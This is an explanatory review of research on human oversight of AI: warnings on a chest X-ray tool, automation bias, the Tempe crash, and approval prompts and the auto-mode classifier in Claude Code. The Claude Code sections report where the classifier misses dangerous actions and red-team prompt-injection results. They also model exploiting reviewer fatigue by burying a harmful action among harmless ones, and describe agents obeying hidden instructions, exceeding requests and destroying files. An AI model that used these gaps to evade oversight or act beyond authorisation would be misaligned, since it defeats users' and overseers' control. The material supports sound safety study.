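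The same warning can therefore help on one kind of image and harm on another. Suppose that, among patients with a collapsed lung, a doctor finds 75% of cases on her own and her errors are independent of the tool's. When they disagree about one of these patients, the tool is right 75% of the time on fixed-machine images but only 33% of the time on portable ones. With the acceptance rates in the table, the general warning would cut her correct answers per 100 disagreements from 70 to 65 on fixed-machine images and raise them from about 53 to 57 on portable ones.

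Researchers often make the AI wrong on half of the questions so that they see enough cases of users following wrong advice and of users rejecting correct advice. A general warning will therefore look more helpful in these experiments than it would in a product that is usually right when it disagrees with the user.

### General disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 paid online participants two logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Participants answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was right about half the time on the logic questions. One group saw it unchanged, and each of the others saw one of three versions:

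- advice with a reminder to verify the information;
- advice with the model's uncertain words highlighted;
- advice without the final answer, which participants had to work out from the reasoning.

Only the reminder made people significantly better at telling right advice from wrong, and only on the logic questions. The other two versions led people to reject more wrong advice on those questions, but apparently more right advice too. None of the three significantly improved final accuracy on either task. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46% with advice. It would have reached 62% if participants had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it.

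The typical participant finished in about ten minutes and saw the reminder four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message, so even the modest benefit on the logic questions may not last.

Vicente and Matute tested a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes in two experiments, with different results. In one, with 198 people, those who read the message misclassified 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for those who did not, a difference of roughly one mistake per person. In the next, with 243 people, the figures were 32% and 35%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

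The message may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had read the message misclassified 15% of those samples, compared with 24% for people who had not read it and 6% for people who never had the AI's advice. This suggests that a warning can stop people from picking up a system's errors, but the difference between 15% and 24% was again not significant.

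Warnings were also unusually likely to help in Vicente and Matute's task, because anyone who looked at a sample again could see which colour was in the majority. By contrast, a junior doctor who takes a second look may still miss the faint signs of a collapsed lung.

### Error rates and descriptions of failures

An overall accuracy figure is more informative than "AI can make mistakes", but people also judge a system by what they see it do. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin et al., 2019) found that both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected people's trust, and that the effect of the stated figure could change with what they then observed.

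The wording of the figure may matter too. Vicente and Matute's first experiment, with 175 students, used the same kind of tissue samples. When the AI was wrong, students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples. Those who had read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those given no figure misclassified 29%. Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should emphasise the AI's error rate. That is sensible advice, since it takes no extra effort, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no figure, but only in the second half of the period with AI advice.

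People still cannot tell from an overall figure which results to check. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people how well an AI performed on particular groups of cases. Their study had 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people recognise the AI's failures and by encouraging them to follow it where it was strong. This matches the pattern in the last row of the table above, which is what supporters of disclosure hope for.

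Cabrera and colleagues wrote the descriptions to be actionable, simple and limited to significant behaviours, meaning those that were common or had the worst consequences. "The tool misses about 4 in 10 collapsed lungs on portable images" would meet these criteria, but a manual with 30 such sentences would not, even if they were all true.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, put this kind of information beside each prediction. They recruited 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000, with help from an AI that was right on 32 of 40 cases. Different groups saw:

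- the AI's prediction alone;
- the prediction, after learning that the AI was 80% accurate overall;
- the prediction and the AI's confidence in it;
- the prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people.

In an experiment that included a control group working without the AI, information about the AI's performance improved people's decisions. Confidence figures and the AI's accuracy for similar people both helped participants judge when to follow it, and accuracy for similar people seemed to work slightly better. But each group had only about 50 people, so the slight difference is weak evidence for choosing one display over the other.

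The researchers also made the test realistically hard by choosing, for half of the AI's errors, cases where the figure on screen was reassuringly high. A notice about portable machines can mislead in the same way as a high figure, because a doctor who learns that the tool works well on images from fixed machines may stop looking for the 1 in 10 collapsed lungs it still misses in them.

### Live signals

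A live signal changes with each answer, so in principle it could show people which answers to check. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence scores and explanations of individual predictions in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. According to a summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), the scores helped people match their trust to the model's performance, but that alone did not improve the decisions people made with the model. The explanations had no noticeable effect on trust.

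More detailed signals have not solved the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and a language model's answers to them. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A comparison group saw no uncertainty information.

| How the screen showed uncertainty | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Change in checking |
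|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 67% | 66% | |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% | No significant fall |
| A score for each step in the reasoning | 67% | 65% | About 40% fewer clicks on links and 30% fewer searches |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73% | 65% | No significant fall |

None of the differences in correct answers was significant. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, and people seem to have relied on the scores for each step instead of checking for themselves. Scores for the whole answer or for each step also made people less confident in their own answers.

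The scores came from the model itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select them for accuracy. The experiment tests the signals that products can easily show today, and better signals might work. The wording of an answer can be an even worse guide to its accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier findings that models answering in English are less accurate when they express certainty.

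Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt more confident in their decisions when the AI showed high certainty, but an explanation of its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

Explanations of the answer itself can be harmful. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

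Sources are a more promising signal because people can check them. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. But sources can also mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 71% to 83% with a language model's help. When the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but rejected wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

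These two findings are compatible, because a source can expose an error when it doesn't support the answer and make the error more convincing when it appears to. The physicians' figures don't prove that the sources caused the change. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those already inclined to believe the advice may have judged its sources more favorably.

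### Practice with feedback

Practice lets people see a system fail before a failure matters. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested training that taught people in which kinds of cases to rely on an AI. In a task with images of road scenes, people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time on their own, but people who used the AI without training scored 77%. The training improved accuracy, but a comparison form of training did not improve it significantly, so the gain probably did not come from familiarity with the task alone.

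The same training had no added effect on a set of exam questions, where the AI scored about 20 percentage points higher than people without it. People who used the AI scored around 75% with or without training, slightly above the AI alone. When a system is that much better than its users, following it almost every time is already a good strategy, so training can add little.

Feedback may also explain part of the success in Behzad and colleagues' experiment. Participants had ten practice cases and learned after every decision whether they had been right. A doctor on a night shift doesn't get this feedback, and may never hear about a collapsed lung that she and the tool both missed. Hospitals would need to provide the feedback to get its benefit.

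### Which form works best?

| What people get | Effect on decisions | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Fewer errors in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, but not in their repeat; no significant gain in accuracy for Bo and colleagues | People saw the message for minutes, not months |
| Description of failures | Could improve accuracy on Cabrera and colleagues' tasks | Tasks unlike clinical work |
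| Live signal | A gain for Behzad and colleagues, none for Villavicencio and colleagues | Many of the signals were themselves misleading |
| Practice with feedback | A gain on road scenes, none on exam questions | Only two tasks |

Practice and descriptions of failures look more promising than general disclaimers because they help people decide which results to doubt. The evidence for them is still thin and comes mostly from studies of people with no professional stake in the answer. Research on clinicians often addresses a different question. For example, *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* varied how much physicians knew about a tool, but its main outcomes were their ratings of the tool, not their decisions.

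The message proposed for the ward, "The tool misses about 4 in 10 collapsed lungs on portable images like this one", describes a specific failure and appears when the image file lists a portable machine. Software can read the machine type far more reliably than a language model can judge its own uncertainty, which is a good reason to expect the message to work better than a confidence score. However, none of these experiments tested such a message on doctors.

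### What happens when people and AI work together

Disclosing a system's limits is one attempt to solve a more general problem: on average, people working with AI have done worse than the better of the two would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI, and found an average loss of 0.23 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers compare results from different tasks. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

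Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (likely range 0.18 to 0.52).

The two comparisons suit different decisions. A hospital that will keep a doctor on every image regardless can use the first, which is encouraging. A hospital deciding whether the doctor or the tool should read a given type of image needs the second. It suggests that showing a person the AI's answer and relying on her to judge when to follow it usually produces worse results than the better of the two would achieve alone.

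Three further results bear on disclosure:

- **Division of labour.** Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This favours sending portable images to a radiologist over warning the doctor about them.
- **Explanations.** Experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people working alone. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations, and the individual experiments above give reasons for doubt.
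- **Participants.** Paid online workers benefited less from AI than other people did. Many of the experiments on warnings used such workers, so they may understate what a motivated professional would do with the same notice.

These are associations across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not claim that they show cause and effect. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers made only small checks. Still, its main result matches that of the 2024 analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

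### The study that would settle the question

The experiment should take place on hospital wards and last at least six months, because a notice that works only in the first week is of little use. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to one of five groups:

1. the X-ray tool with no notice;
2. the tool with a general disclaimer;
3. the tool with the message about portable images, shown only on those images;
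4. the same message, after practice on collapsed lungs that the tool missed;
5. no message, with every portable image going to a radiologist.

Researchers would measure each step separately. Eye tracking could show whether doctors look at the message, and a short question every few weeks could test whether they know what "not flagged" means. The software would record how often doctors accept right and wrong results on each type of machine. An expert panel, without knowing which group each doctor was in, would determine how many collapsed lungs each doctor found and how many false alarms each raised.

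Such a study would have to be large. Suppose doctors without a notice catch half of the collapsed lungs that the tool misses on portable images, and the notice raises this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 170 such misses in each group. If 1 patient in 100 has a collapsed lung, the tool misses 4 per 1,000 portable images, so each group would have to read about 42,500 portable images. Differences between doctors would increase that number.

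With the doctors' consent, researchers could reduce this number by mixing stored images with known diagnoses into the ordinary work. They would have to keep these images rare, because a doctor who sees a missed case every hour will stay more alert than a doctor who sees one every few months.

The results would support the disclosure view if, in the sixth month, doctors who saw the message still caught more of the tool's misses on portable images than doctors with no notice, and accepted just as many of its correct results on fixed-machine images. Even then, the hospital should compare these doctors with the radiologists in the fifth group. If the radiologists found more collapsed lungs in the same total reading time, the hospital should send them the portable images.

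## Can a person catch a failure before it does harm?

A doctor who reads a notice about portable images has to doubt one result already in front of her. An operator who is supposed to prevent harm has a harder job, because she has to notice a failure that nobody warned her about, choose a response and act in time. The EU's oversight rules assume that operators can do this, but research on automation gives reasons to doubt it.

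### Why watching a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators who rarely control the process by hand also lose the skill to do so, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

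If engineers chose the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

People can also miss an error while looking straight at it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They rated each image for suspected cancer on a standard scale, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were right, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

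| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation of the crash in 2019.

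| Time before impact | What the system did | What it told the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Nothing |
| The next 4 seconds | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier movements each time | Nothing |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised the danger, but held back its response for one second | Nothing |
| 0.2 seconds | Ended the delay and planned a gradual slowdown | A warning sound |

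Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber's software could not classify someone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing.

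The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour and was more than 100 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. Hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres, so an immediate alert might have given the operator enough time. However, alerts for every object the system could not classify would have been constant, and operators would have learned to ignore them. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept the manufacturer's braking switched on.

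### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user could do on the computer. Unlike Uber's car, it originally showed an approval prompt before each command or edit, unless the user had already allowed that kind of action.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove that they are careless, because if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started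 with all permission checks turned off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work. They are clearly willing to refuse when they have something they can judge, though many probably do so because they want a different result, not because they have spotted a danger.

### How auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a mode that replaces most of these prompts. Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review and reverse the changes later. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action before Claude takes it.

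The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information with step-by-step reasoning. Both stages receive the user's messages and Claude's actions. They don't receive Claude's explanations, which might make a dangerous action sound reasonable, or the web pages and files Claude has read, which could contain an attacker's instructions. Separate software scans those pages and files and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

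By default, the classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as deleting stored data in bulk, turning off logging, searching for passwords and skipping a safety check. It does not allow an action just because the action relates to the user's goal. If a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", for example, the classifier should stop Claude from deleting copies of the code that colleagues share.

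Anthropic designed the classifier to never approve certain actions, even at the user's request. The main one is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

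This fallback brings in a person when something unusual is happening. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. Mistakes can cluster, though, if the classifier wrongly blocks a step in a legitimate task and Claude keeps trying similar ones.

The March test also shows what Anthropic gave up to reduce interruptions:

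| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 500 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block about 42 of them and the full classifier about 2, but the full classifier misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases. The true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

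In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" is asking Claude to tidy a proposed change to the code, not giving it permission to overwrite the change's history. The user could easily say whether she had agreed to that, because she knows what she meant.

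Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it later became the default on every plan.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

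The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so a person who checks after the classifier may add less than her average catch rate suggests.

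Testers also got worse as the prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

The study has several limits, and they do not all point the same way:

- Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions.
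- Testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so real users might be more careful. On the other hand, people who know they are in a study may pay more attention than usual.
- Each tester saw one planted command, so the study cannot show whether people improve after catching one.
- Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands that auto mode blocked in this study, and the 89% means little without one.

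More importantly, the testers were answering prompts in the middle of other work, so the 13.6% figure is weak evidence of how well someone would do if their only task were to examine one risky change. Anthropic accepts this distinction and still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but it does not report how many dangerous changes such a review catches.

Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

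### Outside tests of the classifier

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, was one of two outside organisations that attacked auto mode at Anthropic's request. It inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had never shown Anthropic some of the attacks, so the improvement was not limited to those Anthropic had prepared for.

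Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest Claude models in auto mode. Even with Claude's permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves stopped most of the attacks. Willison (2026) said he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. A year earlier, he had called the attack rate for Anthropic's browser extension catastrophic.

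*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It used requests that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that external testing found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. Ambiguous requests are a known weakness of the classifier, so the 81% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary work. The test also came before Anthropic's improvements. Even so, it shows that the 89% depends heavily on which dangers the testers choose.

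### When nobody can judge the command

Some approval prompts do not contain the information that anyone would need. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 158 of them, the agent had done confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. The user's review was a factor in 105 reports:

- in 80, the user had let the agent act without asking;
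- in 31, the prompt did not make the effects clear.

Some reports fell into both groups. One prompt was for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code someone has put in that file.

People who have a bad experience are more likely to report it, so these figures cannot show how often agents do harm. They are more useful for showing when people notice it. In the reports that made the timing clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but only after it had happened. Of the reports that described recovery, 40% involved a loss that the user could not fully reverse.

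Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other 3, the system held the changes for the user to accept or reject at the end. Rejecting changes cannot undo a password leak, so the system also asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also check commands once their effects are visible. Their software runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what the command changes, which protected files it reads and whether it tries to go online. An AI model then decides whether to keep the result. They tested the software on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where one version secretly destroyed a file and the other was harmless. With their software,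 harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It blocked 1% of the harmless versions.

One of the six was auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, so the comparison does not measure Anthropic's product. The reason for the improvement still applies to people, because even a careful reader cannot tell which of two commands with identical text will destroy a file.

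### Fewer prompts, or better ones?

If attention runs out, one remedy is to ask less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first, then tires. After C requests, the chance of catching one becomes:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

Here n is the number of requests so far, and the chance of a catch never falls below 20%. If the reviewer's capacity is 25, that chance is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

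Turan applied the model to 125 actions, many of them hard to judge. When a reviewer with a capacity of 25 had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to give this attack a 40% chance of success when the system referred most routine actions to the reviewer.

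This result follows from an assumption about fatigue, which Turan did not measure, and one author labelled all the actions. Anthropic's testers also started far below the model's initial catch rate of 100%. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17% of dangerous commands, asking her less often will not make her a reliable safeguard, so the prompt has to be easier to judge.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent follows hidden instructions, copies the full invoice data into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look correct, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

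In the experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions on requests like this, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
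| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People approved fewer harmful requests when they had more information, but they took twice as long. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance. Even with the summary, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, even though the session was short and they had reason to be suspicious. In a separate test with one agent, harmful actions fell from 43.3% to 5% when the monitoring software blocked actions itself.

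### Rules written in advance

People could also make their decisions before the agent starts, when they are not busy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

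One group approved every action. A second group had an AI model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

The group asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven unrequested actions, the group with the AI model blocked 54%, and the group with its own rules blocked only about 40%. People in the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk, but the experiment was not designed to explain the difference.

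Comparing the 60% with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study doesn't show that ordinary people supervise agents better than professional testers, because the tasks were too different. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third went beyond the request. Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable, because a person might decide she wants the insurance after all.

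A rule protects people only if it decides whether an action is allowed, and "ask" leaves that decision open. A provider could instead recommend "never" for actions that a task does not need and let users make exceptions. Yan did not test that design.

### What developers check

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Careful code reviewers were therefore not significantly more careful about approving actions.

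Knowing about the danger did not seem to help. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that a warning would fix approval prompts, though it does not show that awareness makes people careless.

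Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests:

- 48% said they read requests carefully;
- 34% said they skimmed them;
- 34% said they had become less careful over time;
- 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely.

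These figures are self-reported, and the first in particular may be too generous. The last is more encouraging because it suggests that people save their attention for actions they recognise as risky. One interviewee described an agent's request to delete the C drive, which is an obvious risk because that drive holds the whole system on most Windows computers.

### Which reviews people do well

People seem to review best when the question is about what they want. They often reject plans. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky command. The user is also the best judge of whether "clean up" included deleting something, the question the classifier most often got wrong.

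People can also review visible results. Developers who inspected a line-by-line list of code changes were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, though this may only mean that careful people do both. Reviewing results is safe only if the user can still reverse them. Providers should hold or back up changes until the user has reviewed them, and use a fixed block or require a separate decision before anything permanent.

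People are bad at picking out one dangerous technical command from dozens of harmless ones, and at watching a machine that almost never fails. In those cases, software should check first. It can then ask the user about an action when the right decision depends on her intentions, and show what would happen in plain language: "This will delete 14 branches that your colleagues also use. Did you mean those?"

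The same division would suit the radiologist who oversees the X-ray tool. Checking her random samples is a better use of her time than confirming every "not flagged" result as it appears.

### What would settle the rest

Nobody has measured how well people review a few important actions in their own work when they have enough time and a clear account of the effects. Independent researchers could test this with developers who agree to receive planted commands at unannounced times over six months. The commands would look dangerous but do nothing. Researchers would randomly assign the developers to approve every command themselves, to use a classifier alone, or to use a classifier that refers doubtful commands to them with a summary of the consequences.

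The researchers would have to count harmless actions that people or software refused, as well as dangerous ones that got through. They would need about 800 planted commands in each group to distinguish reliably between a system that stops 89% of dangerous commands and one that stops 93%. With one planted command per developer each month, that would require at least 134 developers per group.

If the third group stopped more dangerous commands than the classifier alone, without refusing many more harmless ones, providers would have good reason to keep asking people about those actions. Otherwise, they should stop counting the prompt as a safeguard and have people review plans and finished work instead. A separate test should cover changes to live systems, where Anthropic still recommends human review. Reviewers in that test should have no other task, because existing studies have left out that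 kind of careful review.

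## When the model fails, should it hand over, do less or stop?

Detecting a failure in time helps only if something safe happens next. The system can hand the task to a person, switch to a simpler function, or stop. Each fallback depends on a condition that may not hold when the failure occurs.

| Fallback | What it depends on | Invented example of how it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over | A person is ready, understands the situation and has enough time | The X-ray tool sends an urgent image to a radiologist who is busy with another emergency |
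| Do less | The simpler function is safe and does not share the original fault | A delivery robot slows down because its camera is dirty, but still needs that camera to avoid people |
| Stop | Stopping does no harm in that place at that moment | A lift stops between floors during a fire |

Designers often use these three responses in sequence, so they also have to decide how long the system waits before moving from one to the next.

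### The handover sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

An automated lane keeping system steers, brakes and accelerates a car while the driver does something else. The rules for approving these systems, in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), cover speeds of up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. When the system cannot continue, the sequence is:

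1. The car signals the driver to take over. For a foreseeable event, such as a motorway exit, the signal must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver does nothing. For a surprise, such as missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem.
2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down but should not normally stop. The car's own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.
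3. Within 4 seconds, the signal becomes more insistent.
4. If the driver has not responded after at least 10 seconds, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill in the safest place it can reach.
5. The car does not move again until someone drives it manually, and the driver cannot reactivate the system without restarting the engine.

After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

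At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for the manoeuvre, takes about another 160 metres. The system may therefore have to drive safely for over half a kilometre after signalling that it cannot continue, and the handover works only if it can still do so.

The car must also check that the driver is available. It looks for at least two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it does not find them, it warns the driver, and after 15 more seconds it signals her to take over. If she fell unconscious just after a successful check, up to 45 seconds could pass before that signal and at least 10 more before the car began to stop. A blink also does not show that she has seen the roadworks ahead.

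### How long drivers need

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the wheel. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter et al., 2019) found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds across 129 studies. But many experiments stage an emergency, which makes people hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was urgent. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and generally longer if they had been reading.

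Drivers can also take the wheel before they are able to drive well. In *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Designers should therefore plan for the slowest drivers, and the car should not treat a hand on the wheel as proof of full control.

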